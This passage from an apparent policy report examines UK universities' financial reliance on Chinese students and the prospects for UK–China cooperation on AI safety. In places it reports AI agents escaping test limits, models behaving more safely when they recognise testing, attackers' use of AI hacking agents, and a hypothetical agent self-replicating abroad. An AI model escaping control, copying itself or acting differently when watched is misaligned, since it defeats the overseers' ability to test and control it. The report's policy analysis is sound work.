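The master's courses lose £60 million immediately. The undergraduate loss grows for three years, as each smaller intake replaces a larger one. The example assumes that the university can cut its costs by only a quarter of the lost fees, because it still has to heat the buildings and pay most of the lecturers. It would run out of money early in the fourth year if it started with £150 million in the bank, or during the second year if it started with £60 million.

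A real university would start cutting costs long before then, and research is an obvious target because it loses money. A fall in Chinese student numbers could therefore reduce AI research in Britain even if none of the missing students would have studied AI. Many universities are already financially weak. In 2025 the regulator, the Office for Students, identified 71 institutions at risk of failure within three years, compared with 10 in 2021, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *The higher education sector's financial crisis*.

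The government leaves the problem largely to the universities. In February 2026 the education minister Baroness Smith told peers that universities must make the financial decisions needed to stay sustainable, while the regulator watches for over-reliance on overseas income "at a sector level" (Parallel Parliament). But a national average can look safe even when a handful of universities are badly exposed, including some of Britain's main centres of AI research.

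### Why is it hard to recruit elsewhere?

The obvious remedy is to recruit more students from other countries. The Russell Group says private surveys suggest that students have a better experience when their foreign classmates come from a range of countries. Universities have opened recruitment offices and campuses abroad, but progress has been slow, and the Russell Group blames visa policy for much of this.

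Since 2024 most master's students have been unable to bring their families, which affects Nigerians and Indians more than Chinese students, who seldom bring dependants. The visa that lets graduates stay to work is a major attraction for Indian applicants, and the government will shorten it in 2027. Both changes apply to every nationality, but they increase the Chinese share of the students who still come.

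The Home Office has also tightened the compliance test that penalises universities when too many of the students they sponsor are refused visas. Britain granted 99.8% of Chinese applications in 2025. Suppose a university sponsors 4,000 applicants from China and 1,000 from a country where officials refuse one in ten. It can expect about 108 refusals, or 2.2%. If it instead sponsors 2,000 from China and 3,000 from the other country, it can expect 304, or 6.1%. Under a 5% limit, the university would fail the test because it had reduced its dependence on China.

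Some universities stopped recruiting in Pakistan and Bangladesh before the new thresholds came in. By September 2026, many more institutions expected to have broken the rules after a late rise in visa refusals, according to Times Higher Education's *V-cs seek answers over ‘late surge’ in UK student visa refusals* (2026). Two months later, *The 10 UK universities with the most international students* (Cox, 2026) reported that student visa numbers had fallen by 23% in a year.

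However, these visa changes do not explain how the dependence began, because UCL's estimated reliance on Chinese fees almost tripled before any of them took effect. Universities chose to recruit more students from China, which had plenty of well-qualified applicants who could pay. The Russell Group accepts that ministers may have good reasons for their immigration rules, but asks them to publish an estimate of how each new rule would affect diversification. These estimates would be cheap to produce and would at least show ministers when Home Office rules conflicted with the regulator's advice.

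Mathieson would prefer a funding system in which universities recruit abroad by choice. In *Letter from Professor Sir Peter Mathieson* (2026), which summarises his evidence, he also objects to a planned levy on international students in England, calling it an extra tax on universities that already struggle. Better funding would cost taxpayers or British students a good deal, and he did not give MPs a figure. But the present arrangement also carries a security risk. *UK universities ‘driven into China’s arms’ by funding woes* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that, after MI5's alert about CGTRI, MPs and research managers linked universities' reliance on China to their shortage of money.

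### Are there more Chinese than British postgraduates?

Chinese postgraduates outnumber British ones in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) taken together at five leading universities, according to UK-China Transparency. The group obtained nationality data for Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial, UCL and Edinburgh from the Higher Education Statistics Agency. Its director, Sam Dunning, told the Business and Trade Committee in June 2026 that the latest year was the first in which this had happened, and that there were "far more" Chinese nationals in engineering.

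The term "postgraduate" covers both taught master's students, who spend most of a year in lectures and on a short project, and doctoral students, who spend three or four years doing original research, often inside a laboratory's core team. Dunning did not separate the two groups. A few minutes later, committee member Charlie Maynard said the finding was that more Chinese than British students were doing STEM doctorates, but the evidence presented that day did not establish this.

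Other figures make Maynard's version doubtful for the country as a whole. International students earned 46% of British doctorates in 2024–25, according to the Russell Group, so the Chinese share was lower. The balance could be different in engineering at Imperial. Five universities that recruit worldwide are also a poor guide to the other hundred or more. If most of the Chinese postgraduates in the data were on master's courses, the finding has more to do with fee income than with who does British research.

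Dunning asked MPs what "British science" means when so many of the scientists are Chinese nationals who may want to work freely with institutions in China. He said this had happened without anyone making a strategic decision. His criticism is fair, but judging by the numbers, Britain would also lose a lot if these students went elsewhere. King's College London's *China question revisited* describes them as an important part of the supply of future researchers. A department that lost half its machine learning doctoral students could not quickly replace them with British graduates.

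### Where do the graduates go?

Nobody has published good figures on how many Chinese AI graduates stay in Britain, return to China or move to a third country. Dunning told MPs that a study of Chinese scientists' careers would be very useful and cited American work as a model.

Most Chinese nationals who earn STEM doctorates in the United States stay there. *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022) found that about 90% of those who graduated between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the country in early 2017. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2025 that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions.

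Britain probably keeps a smaller share. It has fewer highly paid AI jobs, and most of its Chinese postgraduates come for a one-year degree rather than a doctorate. Data from the recruitment company Zhaopin suggest that many go home. Graduates of British universities made up 33.5% of the people who returned from study abroad to look for work in China in 2025, according to China Youth Daily's *调查显示：英国留学市场“总量收缩、结构分化” 中国学生赴英热度不减* (2026). That figure covers every subject and does not show what share of Britain's Chinese graduates returned.

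Chinese cities also compete for these graduates. According to Wonkhe, Shanghai offered graduates of the world's top 100 universities a local *hukou*, the household registration that gives access to better public services. Britain has 16 universities in the QS top 100, so the offer would cover a large part of the Russell Group.

How much a graduate's return to China matters to Britain depends on what she learned and where she works. Someone with a master's degree in data science who joins a bank in Shenzhen adds little to Chinese military power. A doctoral student who spent four years on unpublished methods for controlling drones and then joins a weapons maker may add a good deal. Britain's main interest in the first case is whether it could have employed the graduate itself, while in the second the best time to act was before the student joined the research project.

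### What do students owe the Chinese state?

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. The law gives officials grounds to ask a student in Britain for help, though there are no public figures on how often they do so. A student whose parents live in China might find it hard to refuse even without the law.

Some students also have obligations to their funders. *The Chinese students policing Britain's universities* (Dunning, 2024) reports that the China Scholarship Council, a government body, funds hundreds of doctoral students in Britain and chooses them partly for their political leanings. The council has normally required them to return to China for two years afterwards. A council scholarship is weak evidence that a student is a spy, since the council funds people in many harmless subjects. It is better evidence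 of where the student will work next, so a supervisor should know about it before giving the student access to sensitive unpublished work.

Membership of the Chinese Communist Party raises a similar problem among staff, so Dunning wants them to declare it. If a professor sits on the committee that decides whether to accept a Chinese partner, his colleagues might reasonably want to know that he is subject to the discipline of the party that governs that partner.

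But the party has about 100 million members, many of whom joined to help their careers, so membership alone is weak evidence of a person's intentions. A member whom the party had told to keep quiet could also leave the declaration blank, and the university would have no easy way to check. Staff might also come to assume that every Chinese colleague has something to declare. A narrower rule would fit Dunning's argument better. Universities could ask everyone who takes part in a decision about a foreign partner to disclose any political, financial or official tie to that country.

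### Surveillance on campus

Chinese students are often the targets of the surveillance that British critics worry about. In October 2026 Michelle Shipworth, who teaches at UCL, argued that universities should treat secret monitoring of Chinese students as a grave threat to their safety and well-being as well as an attack on free speech, according to Times Higher Education's *Treat surveillance of Chinese students in UK as ‘welfare threat’* (2026). One practical advantage of her approach is that a student who fears a classmate will report what she says in a seminar may be willing to ask a welfare officer for help, even if she doesn't want to complain publicly about academic freedom.

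The main British evidence comes from UK-China Transparency's survey of China specialists, published in August 2025. Respondents reported harassment, pressure to change their teaching and self-censorship to avoid disrupting funding, and some had heard that Chinese surveillance was widespread (The Guardian, *UK academics studying topics sensitive to China face harassment, survey finds*, 2025). China's embassy replied that the country does not interfere in other countries' affairs (Mosheim, *China’s campus repression being ‘partially replicated’ in UK*).

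Only 50 people took part in the survey, all anonymously, according to JURIST's *Report reveals Chinese influence on UK schools and students* (2025). People who had been pressured may have been more willing to answer, though the most frightened may not have answered at all. The survey is therefore good evidence that such pressure exists in China studies, but not of how common it is there, let alone in computer science. An AI researcher who studies censorship in Chinese language models, or face recognition in Xinjiang, could plausibly face the same pressure.

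China specialists also complain of pressure from the British side. In *The UK is making it impossible to study China honestly*, Brown (2026) wrote that scholars who do not accept that China is an existential threat risk being attacked as "panda huggers". In *The UK's China researchers need more courage*, Dunning (2026) replied that access to China matters, but Britain needs more research on subjects the Chinese Communist Party finds contentious. Both problems could leave the government with fewer people who understand Chinese AI.

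### The Sheffield Hallam case

Laura Murphy, a professor at Sheffield Hallam University, studies forced labour in China. She told the Business and Trade Committee in May 2026 that the Chinese government had been telling the university to silence her since 2022. The university defended her for a time, but she said the pressure grew in 2024. A company she had investigated sued the university, which also faced cyberattacks. Chinese officials interrogated its staff in China, and its website became inaccessible there, which made it harder to recruit students.

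Murphy said the university "decided to choose the student market over my academic freedom." Sheffield Hallam has since apologised to her and said it stopped the work partly because insurance was hard to get. Both explanations could be true, since the lawsuit may have made insurance harder to get. Sheffield Hallam is not in the Russell Group, so a university doesn't need thousands of Chinese students to be open to this kind of pressure. A university short of money may give way to protect a small income from these students, or in the hope of a larger one.

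According to Murphy, Sheffield Hallam refused her repeated pleas to ask the British government for help, and about a year passed before ministers stepped in. The Russell Group told MPs that it knew of no widespread, credible reports of universities giving in to economic coercion. But universities have little reason to publicise decisions to give in, and Murphy feared that Sheffield Hallam had mainly learned to stop putting them in writing.

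In February 2026 the government opened the Academic Interference Reporting Route, which lets senior university leaders report attempted coercion directly to the government through a hotline. Murphy said the Department for Education had put £3 million into a wider programme against foreign interference. The route can help a vice-chancellor who wants to resist coercion, but it is less useful when the vice-chancellor has already decided to give way. A second hotline, which the Office for Students has created for academics, may therefore matter more in a case like Murphy's.

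English universities have also had stronger legal duties to protect academic freedom since August 2025. Mathieson, who leads on international security for the Russell Group, warned that the education department's new contact point would exist alongside RCAT, the government's advice team for research partnerships. A university might not know which to contact if, for example, a Chinese official threatened a scientist to get her data.

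### How much suspicion is reasonable?

Most Chinese students have no known link to espionage. Sarah Edwards, a Labour member of the committee, made this point at the June hearing, saying that people sometimes assume every Chinese student is connected to the state. A witness at another House of Commons hearing thought the usual picture of a student stealing from a laboratory was too narrow, like the picture of a hacker as a man in a hoodie in a basement. The witness said know-how also moves in other ways, including through Chinese programmes that recruit foreign-trained experts.

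Most Chinese students also have access to little worth stealing. About 42% of Chinese applicants for British master's degrees choose business subjects, according to education agency figures reported in China Youth Daily. Even a master's student in AI mostly learns from textbooks, published papers and standard software. There are exceptions, such as projects that use a company's confidential data or take place in a defence-funded laboratory. For these, the university can control who joins and which files they can open, in addition to the ATAS vetting that some applicants must already pass.

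Suspicion based on nationality would be less accurate and would miss a British researcher who shared the same drafts with the same Chinese laboratory. It would also drive useful people away, as American investigations did with many scientists of Chinese origin. A good doctoral applicant whom Britain discourages can go to Singapore or Hong Kong, or stay in China.

Dunning, one of the sharpest critics of universities' ties with China, told MPs that universities should do more to include Chinese scientists. He described a London-born engineering student who speaks Mandarin without a foreign accent, and whose classmates from China stopped speaking to him when they learned where he was born. If Chinese students and their classmates hardly know each other, a student under pressure from an official has fewer people to tell, and her department is less likely to notice that something is wrong.

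## Which AI risks call for cooperation with China, and what has the UK done about them?

Four AI risks could harm Britain no matter how carefully ministers regulate AI at home: attacks using freely downloadable models, help with making biological weapons, an advanced system that escapes its developers' control, and accidents caused by developers racing one another. China can affect all four because it has some of the world's leading AI companies. Since 2023 Britain has invited China to an international summit, paid for a scientific report that had Chinese advisers, and held talks in Beijing. The government has not announced any Chinese promise to test a model before release.

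### Attacks with downloadable models

In autumn 2026, criminals and states sharply increased their use of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to break into computer networks. The NCSC, Britain's cyber defence agency, had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers use software that security experts wrote to test their clients' defences. An AI model directs the software, looking for a way in and learning from each failure. It works faster than a human intruder, searches more thoroughly and costs little to run. Artex, the program now getting the most attention, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October.

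A criminal in any country can download an open-weight model from a Chinese company, run it on rented computers and use it in a cyberattack on a UK hospital. The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks partly to "cheap, capable open models" and partly to people who illegally resell access to closed models. It did not say how many of the open models were Chinese. American and European companies also publish open models, so Chinese cooperation would reduce only part of the threat.

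Chinese developers could help most before they publish a model, because afterwards anyone who has it can retrain it to ignore its safeguards. They could test the model for hacking ability and, if it did too well, delay its release or remove some of that ability. British ministers do not seem to want an end to open models. In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kanishka Narayan, then a science minister, said open models let more developers innovate and experiment.

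Britain can also do a great deal about cyberattacks without China, because fixing security flaws makes an organisation such as a hospital safer whichever country the attacker's AI model comes from. The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agency's head, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents because AI can now find, on a huge scale, flaws that organisations have tolerated for years (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

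Cyber security is also where British and Chinese interests conflict most. Beijing has reason to help catch criminals, because they attack Chinese companies too. But the NCSC expects the Chinese state to use AI for hacking, and a government is unlikely to help weaken tools its own hackers use.

### Biological weapons, loss of control and racing

The two governments' interests are closer on biological weapons, because neither wants terrorists to have them and an infectious disease would not stop at a border. Singer noted that in 2024 OpenAI judged its o1 model able to help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Models have become far more capable since. Britain's AISI can test models whose developers give it access. If China cooperated, Chinese developers would run similar tests before releasing a model, and Chinese companies that make DNA to order would check what their customers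 were buying.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its developers did not intend and cannot reverse. In one small example, in July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits placed on them during a test. A House of Commons committee asked the AI minister about the incident in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). A more capable agent might copy itself onto rented servers in several countries, and if some were in Shenzhen, only people in China could switch those off.

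An accident of this kind could also look like an attack. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese laboratory and starts probing the computers of a British electricity company. Officials in London would see an intrusion from Chinese addresses and might conclude that Beijing had ordered it. A call from the Chinese government explaining the accident could help prevent a dangerous response, if British officials had some reason to believe the explanation.

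Racing makes each of these accidents more likely, because a developer that fears losing its lead may cut testing short. Britain has little power over this. Even if it required six more weeks of tests for any model sold in the UK, American and Chinese companies would still be racing for customers elsewhere. Washington and Beijing would both have to agree to slow down, and each would have to believe that the other was complying. Racing is therefore the risk for which China's participation would matter most and be hardest to get.

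Singer described three steps that leading Chinese and Western scientists had proposed. Governments would agree how to bring their AI safety authorities together in an emergency, stop developers from continuing with models above a certain level of risk, and pay for independent research into ways of checking developers' safety claims. He thought these steps were unlikely to improve China's offensive capabilities. The emergency arrangements would require the least of either side, because nobody would have to stop building anything.

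### The case against relying on Beijing

An agreement on AI would be hard to check because satellites, which can photograph missile silos, cannot show what a company is training inside a data centre. Even inspectors with full access could be misled. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) reports that researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found that some models behave more safely when they recognise they are being tested, and that more capable models are more prone to this. The Chinese government could therefore make a promise in good faith and still not know whether its companies' models complied.

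Some promises are easier to verify than others. AISI can download a Chinese open-weight model and check the developer's published safety results, though only after the release. An emergency phone line needs no inspectors, because either side can call and see whether the other answers. A promise to halt a dangerous training run is much weaker, because nobody yet has a reliable way to check it from outside, so Britain should not give up anything important in return for one.

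Beijing may also want technology or status more than safety, and may hope that talks on safety will lead to looser controls on technology. Days before the first UK–China talks on AI in May 2025, China's ambassador, Zheng Zeguang, called for international cooperation and for testing of AI risks. According to Concordia AI, he also complained that "some in the UK" risked stretching national security too far. In June 2026, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, asked Britain to "define security boundaries in a reasonable way."

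Cooperation with China can be worthwhile even if Beijing's motives are mixed. Britain also gains status from hosting summits, and that doesn't make its concern about AI insincere. A better test of Beijing's intentions is whether it would accept a safety measure that brought it no technology, such as an obligation to report serious accidents. If China agreed only when Britain relaxed its export controls, the sceptics would have good evidence for their view.

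Others worry that ministers will wait for an agreement that never comes. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) concluded that the political economy of AI makes international coordination "close to impossible" at present, because the United States and China both put national advantage first. It advised governments and companies to prepare for a crisis that might make coordination possible.

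There is little sign that contact with China has delayed British action, though. Rishi Sunak announced AISI the week before the Bletchley summit, to which he had invited China. Britain has also been slow to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, to which China is not a party. A peer complained in June 2026 that the government had still not done so nearly two years after signing it, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

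### How worried is China?

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

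*Qiushi* answers to the party leadership, so its essay, though not a policy, is a better guide than an academic paper to what officials may now say. The essay also follows earlier warnings. By October 2024 Premier Li Qiang and Wang Yi had both called for measures to prevent a loss of human control, according to Singer. In July 2025 Zheng Nanning, the expert who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that AI that repeatedly improved itself could escape control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* also reports that leading Chinese and foreign scientists called for red lines that month.

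Scientists from both sides have met regularly. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five sessions of the International Dialogues on AI Safety since 2023, the first in Oxford and the latest in London. The London declaration was about losing control of increasingly autonomous systems. The participants cannot commit their governments, but some, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, are prominent enough that Chinese officials listen to them.

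A scientist whose work raises security concerns in one field can still be a useful colleague in another. Yike Guo, the former Imperial professor who wrote papers on military uses of drones with Chinese colleagues, has also worked on AI safety. In 2025 he and researchers in China published a method that trains a language model to check its own reasoning for signs of deception. Concordia AI reports that the method reduced deceptive behaviour by 43.8% in the researchers' tests.

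China's safety rules are less reassuring than its leaders' speeches. Its first national standards for generative AI, which took effect in November 2025, list 31 risks for companies to test for. These include discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of "core socialist values", so "safety" in China also covers political censorship. Companies must submit evidence of their tests when they register a service. An early technical document also mentioned deception, self-replication and help with malware or biological and chemical weapons, but Concordia AI found that the drafters dropped that passage and never restored it.

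The people writing the next standards seem more interested in such dangers. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs a new standards group. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that at the group's first meeting, in March 2026, he urged colleagues to anticipate frontier risks and suggested that countries might recognise one another's test results. The parent committee listed agent safety among its priorities for the year. In June, Zhou complained in the internet regulator's magazine that Chinese companies build models first and add safety later, according to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026).

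On 3 November, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These measures would fill much of the gap if the standards were mandatory for companies and covered weapons and loss of control.

British officials will also be cautious because of who helps lead the new standards group. One vice-chair comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Another comes from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which the American security company Recorded Future has linked to the Ministry of State Security. MI5 says the Ministry of State Security is also behind CGTRI, the research funder MI5 named in September 2026. Any discussion of testing with China's experts may therefore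 pass some of what Britain shares to Chinese intelligence.

Chinese leaders are probably worried about frontier AI. They have said so for at least two years, both in documents written for the party and in speeches to foreigners. There is much weaker evidence that they have made companies reduce the risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from a Chinese organisation that tests frontier models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

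### Bletchley and the later summits

Sunak's decision to invite China to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, divided his party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak replied that any serious strategy for AI had to at least try to engage the leading AI powers. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology.

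Truss was right about how Beijing uses AI, but that was also a reason to talk to Beijing about what Chinese companies might release. Britain gave up little by inviting China, which took part in the first day's general discussion but not in the smaller meeting on the second day, where allied governments and leading companies agreed on a role for governments in testing models.

The UK and China have often been in different groups since then:

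| Agreement or body | UK | China | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Shared statement of the risks |
| Bletchley agreement on testing, 2023 | Joined | Left out | Governments test some models before release |
| International AI Safety Report, from 2024 | Founder and funder | Named an adviser | Shared review of the science |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Plan to define levels of severe risk |
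| Network of safety institutes, 2024 | Founding member | Not a member | Joint tests and methods |
| Paris declaration, 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | General principles |

The Bletchley Declaration matters mainly because of who signed it. Singer listed the United States, China, the UK, the EU and 25 other countries as signatories, and said Chinese leaders had repeatedly praised the summit since. The signatories recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm and called for a global approach, but they did not promise to test, delay or report anything.

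The governments at Bletchley also backed what became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, chairs the scientists who write it, and about 30 countries, including China, named experts to advise them. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it gives British and Chinese officials a common account of what scientists know about each risk and where they disagree, so that officials can discuss a risk without first arguing about whether it exists. The United Nations has since created its own scientific panel, and a British minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the UK had led on it (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

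At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the Chinese AI company Zhipu joined OpenAI, Google and others in promising to publish a plan for managing severe risks. The promise was voluntary, but it was more specific than any the Chinese government made at a summit.

China signed the leaders' declaration in Paris in February 2025, but the UK and the United States refused (Charter 97, *UK And US Refuse To Sign International AI Declaration*). The declaration called for an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI. Twycross (2025), a British minister, told a peer in a letter that the government agreed with much of the text but wanted more practical clarity on global governance. That complaint is reasonable, since the text was vague, but so was the Bletchley Declaration. The UK's refusal gave China a chance to look more cooperative than the UK without conceding anything.

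China has never belonged to the network of safety institutes in which AISI and its foreign counterparts compare test methods, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Lord Leong, speaking for the government in January 2026, described its members as "like-minded partners", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). China's absence lets the institutes discuss model weaknesses that they would not want a rival's intelligence service to know about. It also means that they do not compare methods with testers from the country whose laboratories make the best open-weight models.

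Groups without China have therefore taken most of the action since Bletchley. Governments now test some frontier models before release, and their institutes run tests together. The safety report is the main exception, since China took part and scientists produced something officials can use. It worked partly because China only had to provide an expert, not open a laboratory or accept a rule.

### What have the talks in Beijing produced?

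Britain and China held their first formal dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025. China sent officials from its foreign ministry, economic planning agency, science and industry ministries and internet regulator. Britain's delegation included officials from the Foreign Office, DSIT, the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business and Trade. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two sides agreed to stay in touch on global AI governance, implement the UN's Global Digital Compact and help developing countries build AI skills.

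The ministry's account does not mention biological weapons, loss of control or pre-release tests. British officials may have raised them, but the UK had not released its own account when Concordia AI wrote about the meeting. Parliament cannot judge whether the talks are worthwhile if it has to rely on what Beijing chooses to publish.

MLex reports a second dialogue on 20 May 2026. Its summary lists the same two chairs and the same Chinese and British departments as the 2025 meeting, and says the two sides again supported practical cooperation and agreed to keep talking about global governance. The details are so similar that this could be a misdated report of the first meeting. But MLex puts the meeting on a Wednesday, which fits 2026, while *China, UK hold AI dialogue to boost safe, inclusive development* (Sun, 2025) puts the first on a Tuesday. If the dialogue did meet again, neither government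 has published any new commitment from it.

Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, visited China from 1 to 3 June 2026 (Ji and Wang, 2026, *China, UK to enhance relations*). In talks with Wang Yi, she listed AI among the fields for closer cooperation, along with energy and climate change, but China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recorded nothing more specific about it. She also discussed AI in Shenzhen with Shaoshan Liu, a robotics researcher, who later argued in *China-UK cooperation vital in ensuring the AI era puts people first* (Liu, 2026) that the two countries should work on problems that neither could solve alone.

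Cooper's visit and the dialogue produced friendly words and some useful contacts. Sun Xiaobo, who led the Chinese side in the dialogue, had become the Chinese foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs by July, according to the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026). British officials therefore know whom they would probably need to call about an AI accident. But they have announced no emergency line, shared test or rule for reporting accidents.

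### China's world AI organisation

China has meanwhile set up its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to create it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony.

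The next day President Xi Jinping told a conference in the city that no single country should dominate AI. He compared its development to a symphony and complained about the "overstretching" of national security, according to PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*. This message will appeal to countries that can't afford their own frontier models and worry about depending on American ones. WAICO grew to 38 members within a month, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

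China had said in June that it would welcome anyone who wanted to join the organization, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Britain has not joined. Later that month, a minister listing the UK's international channels on AI for the Lords named the AI summits, the G7, the United Nations and the safety institutes. Peers tabled a question for 22 July about Xi's call for "extensive international cooperation", according to UK Parliament (2026).

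The UK has good reasons to stay out of WAICO for now. The organisation's stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance, which could cover anything from training courses to safety standards, and nobody has shown that it will test models or investigate accidents. Joining would also lend British support to a body that China proposed and hosts, while the United States is drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they cannot belong to both camps.

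But ignoring WAICO completely would be a mistake. If its members adopt a common test for AI models, Chinese developers may build their models to pass it, and people in Britain will download those models. British officials could read and comment on WAICO's technical proposals without joining. They can also work with China at the United Nations, where both countries already have a seat. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said in November 2026 that countries should write new rules on AI and cyber security at the UN, according to Global Times.

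### What can Britain add to the US–China talks?

When Sunak invited China to Bletchley, the US and China had no regular talks on AI, and Britain could plausibly act as an intermediary. The two governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026). A year later those talks seemed to have stalled, and Concordia AI thought Britain's dialogue with China might help keep China and the West in contact.

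The United States and China agreed to launch a new dialogue on AI during President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, according to CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Their officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At a summit that month, the two presidents agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to the American account in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that Washington had also announced a channel for AI incidents.

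Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included that promise. So far, the US–China talks have produced a channel and a schedule of meetings but no published limit on what either country may build.

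Britain now has less to offer as a go-between. In September 2025 two researchers at the Oxford China Policy Lab called the UK an "essential mediator between AI superpowers," but that claim was stronger when the United States and China were hardly talking. In June 2026 a peer told the Lords that international agreements depend on the willingness of China and, in particular, the United States.

Britain's expertise in testing is harder to replace. The American and Chinese governments divide responsibility for AI among many agencies. Neither has a single institution with both the technical skill to evaluate models and the authority to act on national security, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). An American official who wants to discuss a dangerous model with China may have to consult half a dozen agencies first, and the Chinese diplomat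 they meet may have the same difficulty.

AISI has much of the technical skill in one place, but it cannot stop a company from releasing a model. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and found that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many other countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. She said Britain would publish advice on evaluating models that July. Chinese developers can use published advice without any agreement between governments, although AISI would have to leave out details that could help someone build a weapon. AISI also depends on American companies for access to their models, which limits what it can share with Beijing.

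Britain could also organise countries that are affected by frontier AI but do not lead in it. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued that these countries increasingly see the need to cooperate and that the UK should help them do so. If Britain, Japan, Canada and the EU all asked Chinese developers for the same tests before British, Japanese, Canadian and EU hospitals and banks used a model, developers would have a commercial reason to run them, because refusing would risk losing several markets, though criminals could still download the model.

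Direct talks with China are still useful because the American incident channel does not automatically protect Britain. If a Chinese agent broke into a British electricity company, Beijing might tell Washington first, or tell nobody, and American officials might not pass on what they heard. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials also think that safety talks give Washington useful insight into China's advances and weaknesses. British officials could learn from such talks too, as long as they remember that the Chinese side will be learning about Britain.

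The most useful thing the UK could ask China for is the crisis hotline that MI6's head, Blaise Metreweli, proposed in Doha in December 2026. Each government would name officials who could answer at any hour, and the two would agree on which incidents to report, such as an AI agent leaving its test environment and reaching computers abroad. Neither would have to share code or reveal how its models work. Beijing might stay silent about an accident that embarrassed it, or use the line to deny an attack it had ordered, so British officials would still need their own evidence. They could test the line with simulated accidents to see whether anyone answers and how quickly the call reaches people who understand the technology.

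## Can the UK work with China on AI safety without passing on dangerous capability?

Britain can give China contact details, definitions of AI accidents and blank reporting forms without making any Chinese AI system more capable. Joint testing is riskier, because finding a model's dangerous abilities can also show people how to bring them out. Officials therefore have to decide whether to share a project by looking at what each side would send the other, not just at whether it is called "safety research".

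### How can safety work help a rival?

Some methods that make a model safer also make it more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. The ratings can teach the model to refuse a request for a bomb recipe, but they also teach it to follow instructions, which makes it more useful to armies as well as banks.

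Joint testing could also pass on dangerous capability. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers have to get its best performance out of it. Telling language models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. If AISI found a similar trick while checking a model for knowledge of weapons, a Chinese partner who learned it could use it to improve Chinese models. Anyone trying to give a model a dangerous ability could also use a good test's scores as a target. Some tests also depend on secret information, such as where a city's power supply is weak, which people need to know to write a test of whether AI could black out the city.

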